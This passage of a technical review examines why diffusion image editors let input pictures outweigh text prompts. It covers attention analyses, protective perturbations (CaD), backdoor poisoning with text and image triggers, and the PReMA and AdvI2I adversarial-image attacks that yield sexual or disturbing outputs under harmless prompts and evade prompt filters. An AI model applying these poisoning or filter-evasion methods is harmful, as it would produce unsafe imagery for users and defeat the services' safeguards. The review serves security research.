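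Hsiao and colleagues then weakened the picture's influence directly. Their method, FreeCond, blurs the surrounding image during the early denoising steps and strengthens the signal that marks the masked region. On 600 difficult cases with prompts unrelated to the scene, FreeCond raised the CLIP score from 11.45 to 18.27 for Stable Diffusion's inpainting version and from 14.16 to 22.36 for SDXL's. On ordinary COCO cases, Stable Diffusion's score rose only from 18.67 to 18.82. Since only the inputs to the denoiser changed, those changes caused the gains. This indicates that much of the obstacle was how the model used the picture and the mask, at least where scene and prompt disagreed.

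### When the text term vanishes

Raising the guidance scale is the usual response to an ignored prompt, but it cannot help when the text term in InstructPix2Pix's two-scale formula is zero. Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the denoiser predicts 0.20 from empty inputs, 0.40 from the image alone and 0.40 again from image and text. With $s_I = 1.5$ and $s_T = 7.5$, the guided prediction is

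$$0.20 + 1.5\,(0.40 - 0.20) + 7.5\,(0.40 - 0.40) = 0.20 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.50.$$

Doubling $s_T$ to 15 still gives 0.50, because the text term is 15 × 0 = 0. Lowering $s_I$ to 1 gives 0.40, which weakens the image's influence but adds nothing from the text. If the instruction had moved the last prediction to 0.42, the text term would be 7.5 × 0.02 = 0.15, and a larger $s_T$ would increase it further.

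Stable Diffusion's inpainting version uses a single guidance scale, but the same arithmetic applies because the predictions with and without the prompt both use the surrounding picture. Hsiao and colleagues found that a larger scale mainly added details related to the prompt and did little to make the object fill its mask. This is consistent with guidance amplifying whatever effect the text already has.

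The example covers one number at one denoising step. A real edit involves thousands of numbers over many steps, and a small early difference can grow as the latent changes. A zero text term doesn't always mean a failure. If the instruction is to make a kettle red and the kettle is already red, the two predictions should match. The formula shows how an image could cancel an instruction, but not how often this happens. It also doesn't apply to the open version of FLUX.1 Kontext, so explaining that editor's failures requires examining the network's internals.

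### A shared vector in queries and keys

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing*, examined the query and key vectors in the joint attention of diffusion-transformer editors and found that they cluster around a shared vector. This bias vector differs from layer to layer but stays much the same across denoising steps and input pictures. The key of token $j$ is then the bias vector $b$ plus a deviation $\Delta_j$, and its score with a query $q$ splits in two:

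$$q \cdot k_j = q \cdot b + q \cdot \Delta_j.$$

Text tokens and reference tokens have separate bias vectors. The shared part of the score affects how much attention each group gets, and the deviations determine how the tokens within a group divide it. For example, if the shared part is 2 for text tokens and 3 for reference tokens, and each group has two tokens whose deviations add 1 and −1, the softmax gives the reference tokens 73 per cent of the weight and the text tokens 27 per cent, leaving aside the output's attention to itself. Within each group, the better-matching token receives 88 per cent of the group's share.

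Zhang and colleagues propose that the bias vector represents a fixed "editing action" of the layer, while the deviations describe the content to be edited, and they argue that a large bias can dilute the deviations. They observed the clustering, but this interpretation of it is a hypothesis. Dilution cannot occur between tokens of the same group, because a term shared by all their scores cancels in the softmax. If it occurs, it must come from competition between groups or from the corresponding bias in the queries.

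They also got causal evidence by multiplying the deviations of the reference tokens' keys in Qwen-Image-Edit by a constant and leaving everything else unchanged. An automatic judge scored the results for consistency with the source picture and for prompt following.

| Multiplier on the deviations | Consistency | Prompt following |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.25 | 8.44 |
| 1.00 (unchanged) | 8.52 | 8.48 |
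| 1.05 | 8.75 | 8.37 |
| 1.10 | 8.95 | 7.96 |
| 1.15 | 9.17 | 6.93 |

Stretching the deviations by 15 per cent made the editor preserve more of the picture and follow the instruction much less. In the small example, multiplying the reference deviations by 1.15 raises the reference tokens' total share from 73 to 75 per cent, because the exponential increases more for high scores than it decreases for low ones. The same effect may explain the editor's behaviour, since a real model has many more dimensions and layers in which such gains can accumulate.

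Scaling the bias vector over the same range had no steady effect, which counts against the idea that the vector governs the edit. The experiment shows that the image's keys can shift the balance between image and instruction, and that the variation between tokens is the useful thing to adjust. Zhang and colleagues also tested an older method that multiplies attention weights directly. As its multiplier rose from 1 to 16, consistency rose from 8.52 to 9.24 and prompt following fell from 8.48 to 4.52.

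Zhang and colleagues show that FLUX.1 Kontext had the opposite problem, returning the picture with no visible edit in some ordinary cases. When they applied their method to the text tokens instead, its average prompt-following score rose from 6.91 to 7.42, while consistency fell from 8.91 to 8.68. At least some of these failures therefore arise inside the attention layers and do not require an altered picture. All the runs used a single random seed, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

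Shin and colleagues found a related result in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, which generate pictures from text and have no reference tokens. They generated one picture, then copied its image queries and keys into a second generation with a different prompt. Copying them during the first 20 per cent of the denoising steps was enough to keep the original layout while the new prompt changed the content. Attention among image positions can therefore set an output's structure early, before the prompt has shaped the details.

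### Picture content inside the text tokens

Joint attention also lets text tokens take in information from the reference image. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, traced this flow in the Klein 9B version of FLUX.2, a later model from Black Forest Labs. Their 2,875 editing tasks used instructions that never named the property under study. For example, the reference might be a plain green square and the instruction "draw a chair in this color", so a green chair must have got its colour from the reference.

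FLUX.2 begins with double-stream blocks, which process text and image tokens with separate weights but let them attend to one another. It then uses single-stream blocks, in which all tokens share the same weights. Ge and colleagues intervened on these blocks in three ways and used the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to judge the outputs.

A method called T2I Lens runs an edit, saves the text tokens' internal values partway through, and uses them as the text input of a fresh generation. The fresh run has no reference image and an empty prompt, so anything in its output that resembles the reference must have come from the saved values. Values saved after the eighth double-stream block reproduced the style and general setting of the reference but never a person's identity. The clearest results for colour came from values saved later, at the tenth single-stream block.

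T2I Lens reveals what the text tokens contain, but a model may store information that it never uses. Attention knockout tests whether the model uses this information by blocking one attention route at every layer. Ge and colleagues stopped either the text tokens or the output tokens from attending to the reference, and counted how often the property disappeared. In patching, the remaining intervention, they ran two edits with the same instruction but different references, copied the text tokens' values from one edit into the other, and checked whether the receiving output took on the other reference's colour, style or identity.

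| Intervention and outcome | Colour | Style | Human identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I Lens: property appears | 100.0% | 91.8% | 0.0% |
| Text cannot attend to reference: property lost | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
| Output cannot attend to reference: property lost | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |
| Patching all text tokens: property transfers | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| Patching only the padding: property transfers | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
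| Patching only the instruction: property transfers | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

The knockout and patching results both give causal evidence that, for colour and style, most of the information travels from the reference into the text tokens and from there to the output. Almost all of it travels in the padding, the filler tokens that bring every prompt to a standard length, and almost none in the tokens for the instruction's own words.

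Ge and colleagues tested this route further by stopping the output from attending to the reference and then removing the reference from the computation after a chosen block. In the examples they show, a cartoon style survived if the reference stayed until the eighth double-stream block, and a colour survived if the reference stayed until the tenth single-stream block. By those points, the text tokens held the information needed to reproduce the style or colour.

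The evidence on identity is less clear. Ge and colleagues write that a person's identity skips the text tokens entirely and that cutting the text route barely changes it, but cutting that route destroyed identity in 45.6 per cent of cases. Cutting the direct route destroyed it in 76.7 per cent, so the direct route clearly matters more. Patching never transferred identity at a meaningful rate. The text tokens may help the model use the face without containing the identity themselves. Blocking connections at every layer may also disturb the output in ways unrelated to the route being tested.

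In these tasks, the prompt left the colour or style to the reference image, so the two did not conflict. The results still show that attention to text tokens is a poor measure of the prompt's influence, because some of the information those tokens carry comes from the image. They also show that blocking direct attention to the image does not eliminate its influence.

### Forcing an editor to copy its input

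*Copying as Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) sets the attention weights of FLUX.1 Kontext by hand to test directly whether attention to the image can override the prompt. One intervention sets the share of attention that output positions give to the reference image to zero and scales up the other shares. Another gives the reference all of the attention. If the original shares were 0.2 for text, 0.5 for the output and 0.3 for the reference, the first intervention would change them to about 0.29, 0.71 and 0, and the second to 0, 0 and 1.

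When attention to the reference image was removed, the model still produced plausible pictures that followed the instruction. Forcing attention onto the reference made the model copy the input, and the copy became more complete as the intervention was extended from the first double-stream block to later ones. In a control with a solid black reference, forcing turned the output black, while under removal the model still drew what the prompt requested. On ten photographs, PickScore, a learned measure of how well a picture fits a caption, barely changed under removal and dropped under forcing.

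This is causal evidence that a few early blocks can determine whether Kontext edits or copies, even when later blocks can still attend to the text. It does not show that ordinary failures have the same cause, because a share of 1 is far above what Lin and colleagues measured in normal use. Forcing also stops the output from attending to the text and to itself, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more attention to the reference from the effect of less attention to the text.

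Abdel Magid and colleagues then looked for a way to produce the same behaviour by changing only the picture. Their method, Copying-as-Defense or CaD, is a protective perturbation. The photograph's owner needs white-box access to the editor but need not know what instruction someone will later type, because the optimization uses an empty prompt. It searches within the perturbation budget for the change that minimizes the average of

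$$(1 - r)^2,$$

where $r$ is the share of attention that an output position gives to the reference. The average covers all output positions and attention heads in the selected early blocks, which are the first ten double-stream blocks in Kontext.

Squaring the shortfall makes neglected positions count more. Two positions with $r = 0.5$ have an average squared shortfall of 0.25, while one with $r = 1$ and one with $r = 0$ have an average of 0.5, although the mean attention is the same. Abdel Magid and colleagues wanted this property because a face may cover very little of a photograph. The subject took up 92 per cent of the image tokens in a close-up but only 31 per cent in a full-body picture, where the face took up 5 per cent. A plain average could therefore improve through the background alone.

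CaD was tested on Kontext and on FIBO Edit, another diffusion-transformer editor, which takes structured prompts. The test images were 20 portraits from InpaintGuardBench and 30 synthetic full-body photographs from BodyBench, with 15 edits each, for a total of 750 edits per editor and method. The main comparison used ε = 12/255. The baselines were three other perturbations: PhotoGuard, which acts on the latent encoder; DeContext, which lowers attention to the reference; and Diff-PGD, which disrupts the denoiser's prediction. The table gives the edit success rate, so a lower figure means stronger protection.

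| Editor and pictures | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | DeContext | Diff-PGD | CaD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kontext, portraits | 82.0% | 78.0% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 16.0% |
| Kontext, full-body | 81.6% | 81.8% | 24.9% | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| FIBO Edit, portraits | 80.0% | 82.3% | 59.7% | 52.7% | 18.3% |
| FIBO Edit, full-body | 81.8% | 81.3% | 66.4% | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Average of the four | 81.4% | 80.9% | 43.0% | 49.1% | 24.0% |

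Both editors carried out about four in five edits on unprotected photographs, so the picture does not normally outweigh the prompt in them. CaD cut the average rate to 24.0 per cent, compared with 43.0 per cent for DeContext. Abdel Magid and colleagues report this difference of 19 percentage points as a 44.3 per cent reduction relative to DeContext. They also report a 70.6 per cent reduction relative to the unprotected rate, or about 57 percentage points.

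CaD's results vary considerably around these averages. Its lead over DeContext ranges from 5 points on Kontext's portraits to 41 points on FIBO Edit's portraits. On FIBO Edit's full-body pictures, CaD failed to block more than half of the edits, and Diff-PGD did better.

An edit can fail without the output being a copy of the input image. The judge, a vision-language model, required the output to carry out the instruction, preserve the person's identity and unrelated content, and avoid major flaws, so an output that followed the instruction but showed a different face counted as a failure. Other measures, such as PickScore, help distinguish these cases. On full-body pictures in Kontext, DeContext cut edit success to 24.9 per cent but left PickScore almost unchanged, at 22.29 against 22.42 without protection. The editor apparently still drew what the prompt described, but with a less recognizable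 person. CaD lowered PickScore to 18.66, so its outputs matched the prompt much less.

Under CaD, the image outweighed the prompt in most of these cases, but the outputs were not clean copies of the original picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared the faces in the original and edited pictures with ArcFace, a face-recognition model. A faithful copy should score close to 1, but CaD's averages ranged from 0.16 to 0.33, compared with 0.78 to 0.94 for edits of unprotected pictures. They describe the results as often lossy copies, and some FIBO Edit outputs contained visible artefacts.

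Abdel Magid and colleagues optimized two perturbations with the same blocks, budget and number of steps, differing only in whether they lowered or raised attention to the reference. Kontext's edit success on full-body pictures was 80.7 per cent with the one that lowered attention and 5.1 per cent with the one that raised it, which supports the copying mechanism. Lowering attention can still work in other blocks. DeContext, which works on later, single-stream blocks, brought the rate down to 24.9 per cent on the same collection.

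The argument about small faces has weaker support. If DeContext's main weakness were averaging over the whole picture, it should protect full-body photographs much less than portraits. The edit success rate for full-body photographs was only 4 points higher on Kontext and 7 points higher on FIBO Edit. The full-body and portrait collections also differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

CaD takes relatively little compute, because the computation can stop after the last selected block. Protecting one picture against Kontext took about 11 minutes, compared with 16 for DeContext, and most of the effect appeared within the first three minutes. At the smaller perturbation budget of 8/255, CaD already brought edit success on full-body pictures in Kontext to near zero, while more than half of the edits still succeeded against DeContext and Diff-PGD. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test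 whether the protection survives compression, resizing, added noise or deliberate removal. They optimized each perturbation with access to the target editor, so their results do not show how well it would work against an editor it was not optimized for.

### Hidden triggers and a case where text wins

Training can also make the text outweigh the image, as happened when Wang and colleagues poisoned InstructPix2Pix using portraits as the training pictures. The image trigger was a visible pattern, such as a stop sign, and the text trigger was a word or phrase, such as "latte coffee". The triggers were meant to make the model output a preset picture of a cat. In some runs, every poisoned example contained both triggers. In others, equal shares contained only the text trigger, only the image trigger, or both.

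After training, they switched each trigger on and off and compared the outputs. They scored an output by its CLIP similarity to the cat minus its similarity to the normal result. A trigger's contribution is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds when the other is already present. Suppose the score is −0.50 with no trigger, −0.45 with the image trigger, 0.45 with the text trigger and 0.45 with both. The image trigger then contributes

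$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.05) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.025,$$

and the text trigger contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.90) = 0.925.$$

In the 18 settings that Wang and colleagues tested, the text trigger contributed between 0.74 and 1.00, far more than the image trigger in every case. They call this backdoor modality collapse, because an attack built on two inputs ends up depending on one. Combining the triggers never gave more than the sum of their separate effects, and the measured interaction was negative in every setting. A negative interaction doesn't necessarily mean that the triggers interfere with each other. The example above also gives one, −0.05, only because the text trigger leaves nothing for the image trigger to add.

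When Wang and colleagues trained models with only an image trigger, it produced the cat in 61 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 99.6 per cent for a text trigger trained alone. The image trigger lost most of its influence when the model could learn from both triggers.

Switching the triggers on and off shows which one causes the trained model's output, but the reason for the imbalance remains a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues suggest that text produces stronger and more consistent training signals, and that the model discards fine image detail when the two inputs do not align well. The clean examples may also have helped the text trigger. Each one trained the model to reproduce its input portrait unchanged, so the caption normally had little effect. A rare phrase could then change the output without disrupting normal behavior, whereas the image trigger appeared in an input that the model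 was otherwise learning to copy. Wang and colleagues tested no editor newer than InstructPix2Pix.

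## Altering the input image under a fixed prompt

Some editing services write the prompt themselves. A shop's website, for example, might let customers upload a photograph and always apply the instruction "replace the background with a beach". Because customers can't type anything, a filter for harmful prompts has nothing to catch. In *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model*, Wang, Ge and Wang (2025) asked whether someone who controls only the input image can still control the output. Their Prompt-Restricted Multi-modal Attack (PReMA) alters only the image, leaving the prompt and the model unchanged.

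The idea of attacking through the input image came from ordinary failures. Given the same mask and the same prompt, for a painting of an elven castle, the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 added a castle to some pictures but not to others. This failure to follow the prompt is called prompt neglect. If a picture can cause it by accident, an attacker might be able to design one that causes it reliably and also determines what appears instead.

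### A target picture in place of a prompt

In PReMA, the attacker chooses a target picture and a region of the output in which it should appear. Suppose a service always applies the prompt "generate some flowers" and the attacker wants a bowl of fruit. The attacker adjusts the pixels of the uploaded picture until the model's output, with the flower prompt still in place, resembles the fruit bowl inside the region. The quantity to minimize is

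$$J = \big\lVert \, [\,G(x, m, y) - x_{\text{target}}\,] \odot m \, \big\rVert^2,$$

where $G(x, m, y)$ is the finished output for picture $x$, mask $m$ and prompt $y$. The mask is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies it with the difference pixel by pixel. If three pixels of the output are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the target has 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the mask is 0, 1 and 1, then the first pixel does not count and $J$ = 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. For style transfer, which redraws the whole picture, the mask is 1 everywhere.

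This is a white-box attack, and its calculations run through the latent encoder, every denoising step and the decoder. The prompt appears in the formula only as a constant.

Wang and colleagues tested PReMA with 50 source pictures and 20 harmless prompts, such as requests for a bird in a blue sky or for floral patterns in pastel colours. The targets were unsafe pictures, either sexual or disturbing, that they generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They checked the outputs with two automatic detectors: the safety checker distributed with Stable Diffusion, and Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images in general. The attack success rate is the share of outputs that a detector flagged. The table gives the results for four inpainting models, all with the same prompt.

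| Model | Sexual, safety checker | Sexual, Q16 | Disturbing, safety checker | Disturbing, Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 80% | 48% | 48% | 78% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 74% | 54% | 40% | 70% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 60% | 28% | 46% | 72% |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | 50% | 24% | 34% | 78% |

All four models date from 2022 or 2023, so the rates are historical. Repeating the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each of the 20 prompts gave an average rate of about 60 per cent, with little difference between prompts.

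In another test, they optimized each picture for one prompt and then used it with four others. For sexual content, the two detectors averaged 62 per cent with the original prompt and between 57 and 62 per cent with the others. For disturbing content, they averaged 63 per cent with the original and between 53 and 62 per cent with the others. The attacker therefore doesn't seem to need the service's exact prompt. The details are somewhat uncertain, because in the appendix the original prompt is labelled as the first on the list, and one of the four supposedly new prompts has the same label.

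For style transfer on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the averages were 68.5 per cent for sexual content and about 60 per cent for disturbing content, and again changing the prompt made little difference. In a separate test on the same model, in which six people judged the outputs, PReMA also reduced detection by the built-in safety checker.

### What a single attention layer can produce

Wang and colleagues support the attack with a short derivation. They imagine a denoiser with one cross-attention layer, pick any desired output, and solve the layer's formula for the image input that would produce it under a given prompt. They conclude that for any prompt and any desired content, some input image can produce that content, and that the same holds for many layers and denoising steps.

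The derivation fails at the first step. The output of a cross-attention layer is a weighted average of the prompt's value vectors,

$$A = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_N v_N,$$

with positive weights that sum to 1. The image affects only these weights. Take a prompt with two tokens whose values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output is then $(w_1, w_2)$, and its two numbers always sum to 1. An image can produce (0.3, 0.7) by making the second token's score higher by about 0.85. It can never produce (2, 2), whose numbers sum to 4. Solving the formula backwards requires weights that do not exist for such a target.

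This limit would make the prompt much more powerful than PReMA's results suggest, because the image could only choose among mixtures of what the prompt supplied. Real denoisers escape it by adding the layer's input back to its output. If $h$ is the image representation entering the layer, the next layer receives

$$h + A(h).$$

Let the query equal $h$, and let the two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). For $h$ = (1.5, 1.5), both scores are equal, so each token gets a weight of 0.5 and the attention output is (0.5, 0.5). Adding $h$ gives (2, 2), the target that attention alone could not reach. A second prompt has the same keys but the values (3, 0) and (0, 3). With this prompt, $h$ = (0.5, 0.5) gives an attention output of (1.5, 1.5) and the sum is again (2, 2), so the change in the input image offsets the change in the prompt.

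The example generalizes. For any input, the attention output stays within the region spanned by the value vectors, and it changes smoothly with $h$. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, for every target $t$ there is an $h$ such that $h + A(h) = t$. The conclusion therefore holds for one layer, but for a different reason. The image reaches the target through the skip connection around the attention layer, and the prompt only shifts the input required.

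This argument still doesn't prove that the attack works on a real model. The attacker controls $h$ only indirectly, by choosing pixels whose values have a limited range. A latent encoder, random noise and many other layers lie between the pixels and $h$, so only experiments can show whether some picture produces the required $h$. The added path is also just one of several that bypass the prompt, along with convolutions, self-attention layers and an inpainting model's extra input channels.

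The prompt-transfer results give some reason to prefer this explanation, since the average success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points for any of the new prompts. If the attack worked by choosing mixtures of the prompt's value vectors, an image optimized for one prompt should often fail with another, because the new prompt would supply different vectors. An image that acts mainly through its own path should keep working when the prompt changes.

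### How much the success rates prove

The measurements omit several things needed to interpret a rate such as 80 per cent, most importantly a limit on how far the pixels may change. PReMA keeps colour values within the range of an ordinary image file but does not restrict how far they can differ from the original picture. Wang and colleagues describe the perturbations in one test as imperceptible but do not report their size.

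Without a limit on how much the attacker can change the image, some successes could be trivial. An attacker could draw parts of the fruit bowl around the masked region, and a model that continues its surroundings might complete the bowl. The problem is greater for style transfer, where the model is supposed to preserve the content of its input, so uploading the target picture itself would probably count as a success. An attack with visible changes can still be useful to someone who uploads the picture directly, but it is weaker evidence that the model responds to something people cannot see.

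The tables also omit the clean rate, the share of outputs that the detectors flag when the source pictures are unaltered. If a detector flagged 10 of the 50 clean outputs, an attack rate of 80 per cent would be an increase of 60 points. The tests across models, described below, partly fill this gap. Pictures optimized on Kandinsky 2.2 had little effect on other models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safety checker flagged 8 per cent of the resulting outputs and Q16 flagged 14 per cent. The clean rates for that model and prompt were probably no higher, unless the altered pictures suppressed flags. PReMA's direct attack achieved well above those rates, at 80 and 48 per cent.

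No such estimate is available for disturbing content. Q16's rates in that category are 70 to 78 per cent for all four models. This could mean that the attack works equally well on each model, or that Q16 flags most outputs in this setting.

The detectors may have disagreed because the safety checker was more sensitive to sexual content and Q16 to disturbing content, but the disagreement makes the averages hard to interpret. With rates of 80 and 48 per cent on the same outputs, the share flagged by both detectors could be from 28 to 48 per cent, and the share flagged by at least one could be from 80 to 100 per cent. The published average of 64 per cent measures neither share. The rates would be easier to interpret if we knew how often each detector flags the target pictures themselves. If Q16 flagged only half of the sexual targets, a rate of 48 per cent could reflect almost perfect reproduction.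 The distance between output and target, which the attack minimizes, would be a more direct measure, but Wang and colleagues show it only as training curves.

The sample is small too. If the 80 per cent rate comes from 50 pictures, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. Repeated measurements vary by a similar amount. The direct attack on Kandinsky 2.1 scored 60 per cent with the safety checker in one table and 50 per cent in another, apparently under the same conditions. One style transfer result is 89 per cent, which is impossible with 50 pictures, so either that test used a different number or the figure is a misprint.

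The number of denoising steps is also unclear. According to the main text, the models used 50 steps by default, but according to the appendix, Wang and colleagues reduced the number to 5 because of limited memory. Both figures could be correct if they optimized the pictures with 5 steps and tested them with 50. The attack would then survive a considerable change of settings, which would strengthen the result. If they also tested with 5 steps, the rates may not apply to a service that uses 50. They also do not report whether they used the same random starting noise for optimization and testing. A service normally draws new noise for each request, so a picture that works with only one starting noise would be of little use to an attacker.

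### Pictures that work better on another model

To study transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues optimized images on each of the four inpainting models and tested them on all four. The table shows the average result from the two detectors for sexual content. The white-box results are in bold on the diagonal.

| Optimized on | Tested on SD 1.5 | Tested on SD 2.0 | Tested on Kandinsky 2.1 | Tested on Kandinsky 2.2 |
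|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | **61%** | 45% | 47% | 61% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42% | **58%** | 46% | 53% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 16% | 13% | **40%** | 35% |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | 11% | 12% | 17% | **40%** |

Pictures made on the Stable Diffusion models also worked on the Kandinsky models, but hardly any made on the Kandinsky models worked on Stable Diffusion. Pictures made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 61 per cent on Kandinsky 2.2, while an attacker with full access to Kandinsky 2.2 reached only 40 per cent. This is the strangest result, because access to the target should be an advantage.

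Wang and colleagues point out that Kandinsky uses components from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, so information learned on Stable Diffusion may carry over to Kandinsky. This overlap could explain why transfer works in one direction, but not why it works better than a direct attack.

Incomplete optimization is a more likely explanation. The attack ran for 300 rounds on every model, but in the appendix the loss levels off only after about 1,000 rounds on the Stable Diffusion models and more than 3,000 on the Kandinsky models. Wang and colleagues recommend 3,000 rounds for Kandinsky. The 40 per cent figure therefore comes from an attack stopped at a tenth of the recommended length, and a longer run might well exceed 61 per cent. The short runs would also help explain why pictures made on Kandinsky failed on other models.

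Kandinsky 2.2 may also often produce flagged images from these source pictures without any attack. Its lowest rate in the table is 35 per cent, for pictures made on Kandinsky 2.1, while every other model has at least one entry below 20 per cent. This could instead be because the attack transfers between two similar models.

For pictures altered using Stable Diffusion 1.5, the Q16 detector flagged 42 per cent of outputs from that model but 56 and 60 per cent of outputs from the two Kandinsky models. If Q16 were responding to the target content, the rate should be highest on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the attack controls the output best. Q16 may instead be flagging distorted bodies or other defects that appear when an altered picture is given to a different model. Visible traces of the target in the altered pictures could also contribute, since PReMA sets no limit on pixel changes.

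On Kandinsky 2.2, the transferred pictures succeeded more often than the direct ones, by 12 points with the safety checker and by 30 points with Q16. In a sample of 50, chance could explain the smaller gap but hardly the larger one. Wang and colleagues don't report success rates for unaltered pictures on Kandinsky 2.2 or for a direct attack of 3,000 rounds, which would test the two leading explanations. They ran the longer attacks but show only loss curves and sample images for them. Among the limitations, they name poor transfer between architectures as an obstacle to real attacks.

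### AdvI2I, a year earlier

Two earlier attacks had manipulated a model's output through adversarial images alone, although Wang and colleagues call PReMA the first to do so and cite neither. *AdvI2I*, by Zeng, Cao and colleagues, described one in October 2024, a year before PReMA, and was presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. The other, the attack on IP-Adapter, dates from April 2025. PReMA adds the ability to specify a particular picture and place it in a particular region.

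Wang and colleagues do discuss *MMA-Diffusion*, by Yang, Gao and colleagues, as a predecessor, but it used images for a different purpose. *MMA-Diffusion* combined an attack on the prompt filter with an attack on the safety checker that examines the output. The prompt still requested the unwanted content, in words that the filter did not recognize, and the model followed the prompt. The attacker altered the input picture, within a stated perturbation budget, only so that the checker would pass the result. In AdvI2I and PReMA, the prompt is harmless, so the unwanted content has to come from the picture.

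Zeng and colleagues turned to images because text attacks had become easy to detect. The five methods they tried for writing adversarial prompts succeeded in 48 to 100 per cent of cases without a filter, but in 2 to 20 per cent when a language model screened the prompts.

Unlike PReMA, which targets a specific picture, AdvI2I targets a concept, such as snow. The attacker takes many pairs of prompts, one with snow and one without, and averages the differences between their embeddings to obtain a direction that represents snow. Adding this direction to the embedding of "a street in the evening" should make the model draw a snowy street. The attacker then trains a separate network to alter pictures. Given an altered picture and the plain prompt, the model should produce nearly the same latent as it would from the original picture and the shifted embedding. After training, the network can alter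 new pictures without a new optimization for each one. Like PReMA, the method requires white-box access to an editing model.

The tests covered InstructPix2Pix and the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 200 picture-prompt pairs. A detector found nudity in 81.5 per cent of InstructPix2Pix's outputs and 82.5 per cent of the inpainting model's. For violence, the rates were 80.0 and 81.0 per cent. Success was somewhat lower on pictures absent from the network's training data, at 68.5 per cent for nudity on InstructPix2Pix and 76.0 per cent on the inpainting model. With new prompts, the rates were 75.0 and 76.5 per cent.

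Zeng and colleagues also tried an attack on the latent encoder and decoder alone. Its success rate was 19.0 per cent on InstructPix2Pix and 41.5 per cent on the inpainting model. This suggests that errors in the encoder explain only part of AdvI2I's success and that much of it depends on how the denoiser responds to the image. PReMA has no comparable test because it optimizes through the encoder, denoiser and decoder together.

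Unlike PReMA, AdvI2I has a stated perturbation budget, but it is large. The default of 64/255 is about a quarter of the colour range and eight times the default in Chen and colleagues' attack on IP-Adapter. Halving it reduced success on InstructPix2Pix only from 81.5 to 76.5 per cent, and doubling it raised success to 84.5 per cent. The reported peak signal-to-noise ratio for the attacked pictures is 18.8 decibels. If this compares them with the originals, a typical pixel value changed by about 29 of 255 steps. A change that large would usually be easy to see, although Zeng and colleagues call the attack stealthy.

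AdvI2I also does not report how often unaltered images produce flagged outputs under harmless prompts. This omission is more serious because the source pictures came from a collection of suggestive photographs of people, from which Zeng and colleagues had removed those that a classifier judged unsafe. An image-editing model might sometimes reveal more skin in such photographs without an attack. The detector's criteria were also broad enough to count a bare male chest.

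A smaller experiment includes the missing control. Zeng and colleagues reversed the purpose of the attack, altering pictures to carry the concept of wearing clothes. They then prompted the inpainting model for nudity. It produced nudity in 96.5 per cent of cases with the original pictures and in 24.5 per cent with the altered ones. Only the pictures differed, so the 72-point drop is good evidence that an altered picture can override an explicit prompt in this model. The experiment does not show how often the outputs were otherwise usable.

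Defences against AdvI2I had mixed results. On InstructPix2Pix, two techniques that use text guidance to steer the output away from named concepts lowered the attack's success rate for nudity by only 2.0 and 3.5 percentage points. Adding random noise to the input picture lowered it from 81.5 to 64.5 per cent. On the inpainting model, DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the input, lowered it from 82.5 to 72.5 per cent. A safety checker on the output was the most effective, reducing success on InstructPix2Pix to 18.0 per cent, but a version of AdvI2I adapted to the defences still reached 70.5 per cent.

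### From image editors to video generators

Zeng and colleagues also took pictures altered for the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gave them to other models.

| Tested on | Success rate for nudity |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting (white-box) | 82.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 inpainting | 80.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 inpainting | 84.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 inpainting | 34.0% |
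| FLUX.1-dev with an inpainting add-on | 74.0% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 62.5% |

As with PReMA, one transferred attack succeeded more often than the direct one. AdvI2I succeeded against Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 84.0 per cent of cases with pictures made on version 1.5, but in 78.5 per cent when Zeng and colleagues trained it on 2.1 itself. Each test had 200 cases, so chance could explain the difference.

The drop on Stable Diffusion 3.0 is harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this model cannot easily draw nudity because its developers removed explicit pictures from the training data. The result for FLUX.1-dev gives this idea some support. Both models are diffusion transformers and differ considerably from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the change in architecture does not obviously explain why the attack works less well on Stable Diffusion 3.0 than on FLUX.1-dev. A test with a harmless concept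 such as snow could distinguish between the explanations. If the altered pictures produced snow on Stable Diffusion 3.0 as often as on the other models, the missing training data would probably explain the drop. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier.

In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 11,024 attacks on generators that produce video with sound. They wanted to include adversarial images and tried AdvI2I on three video generators, LTX-2, Wan2.2 and daVinci-MagiHuman. The perturbations did not transfer reliably, so they left this type of attack out. They publish no success rates for these trials and do not describe them in detail, so the attack may have had no effect at all or may have succeeded occasionally.

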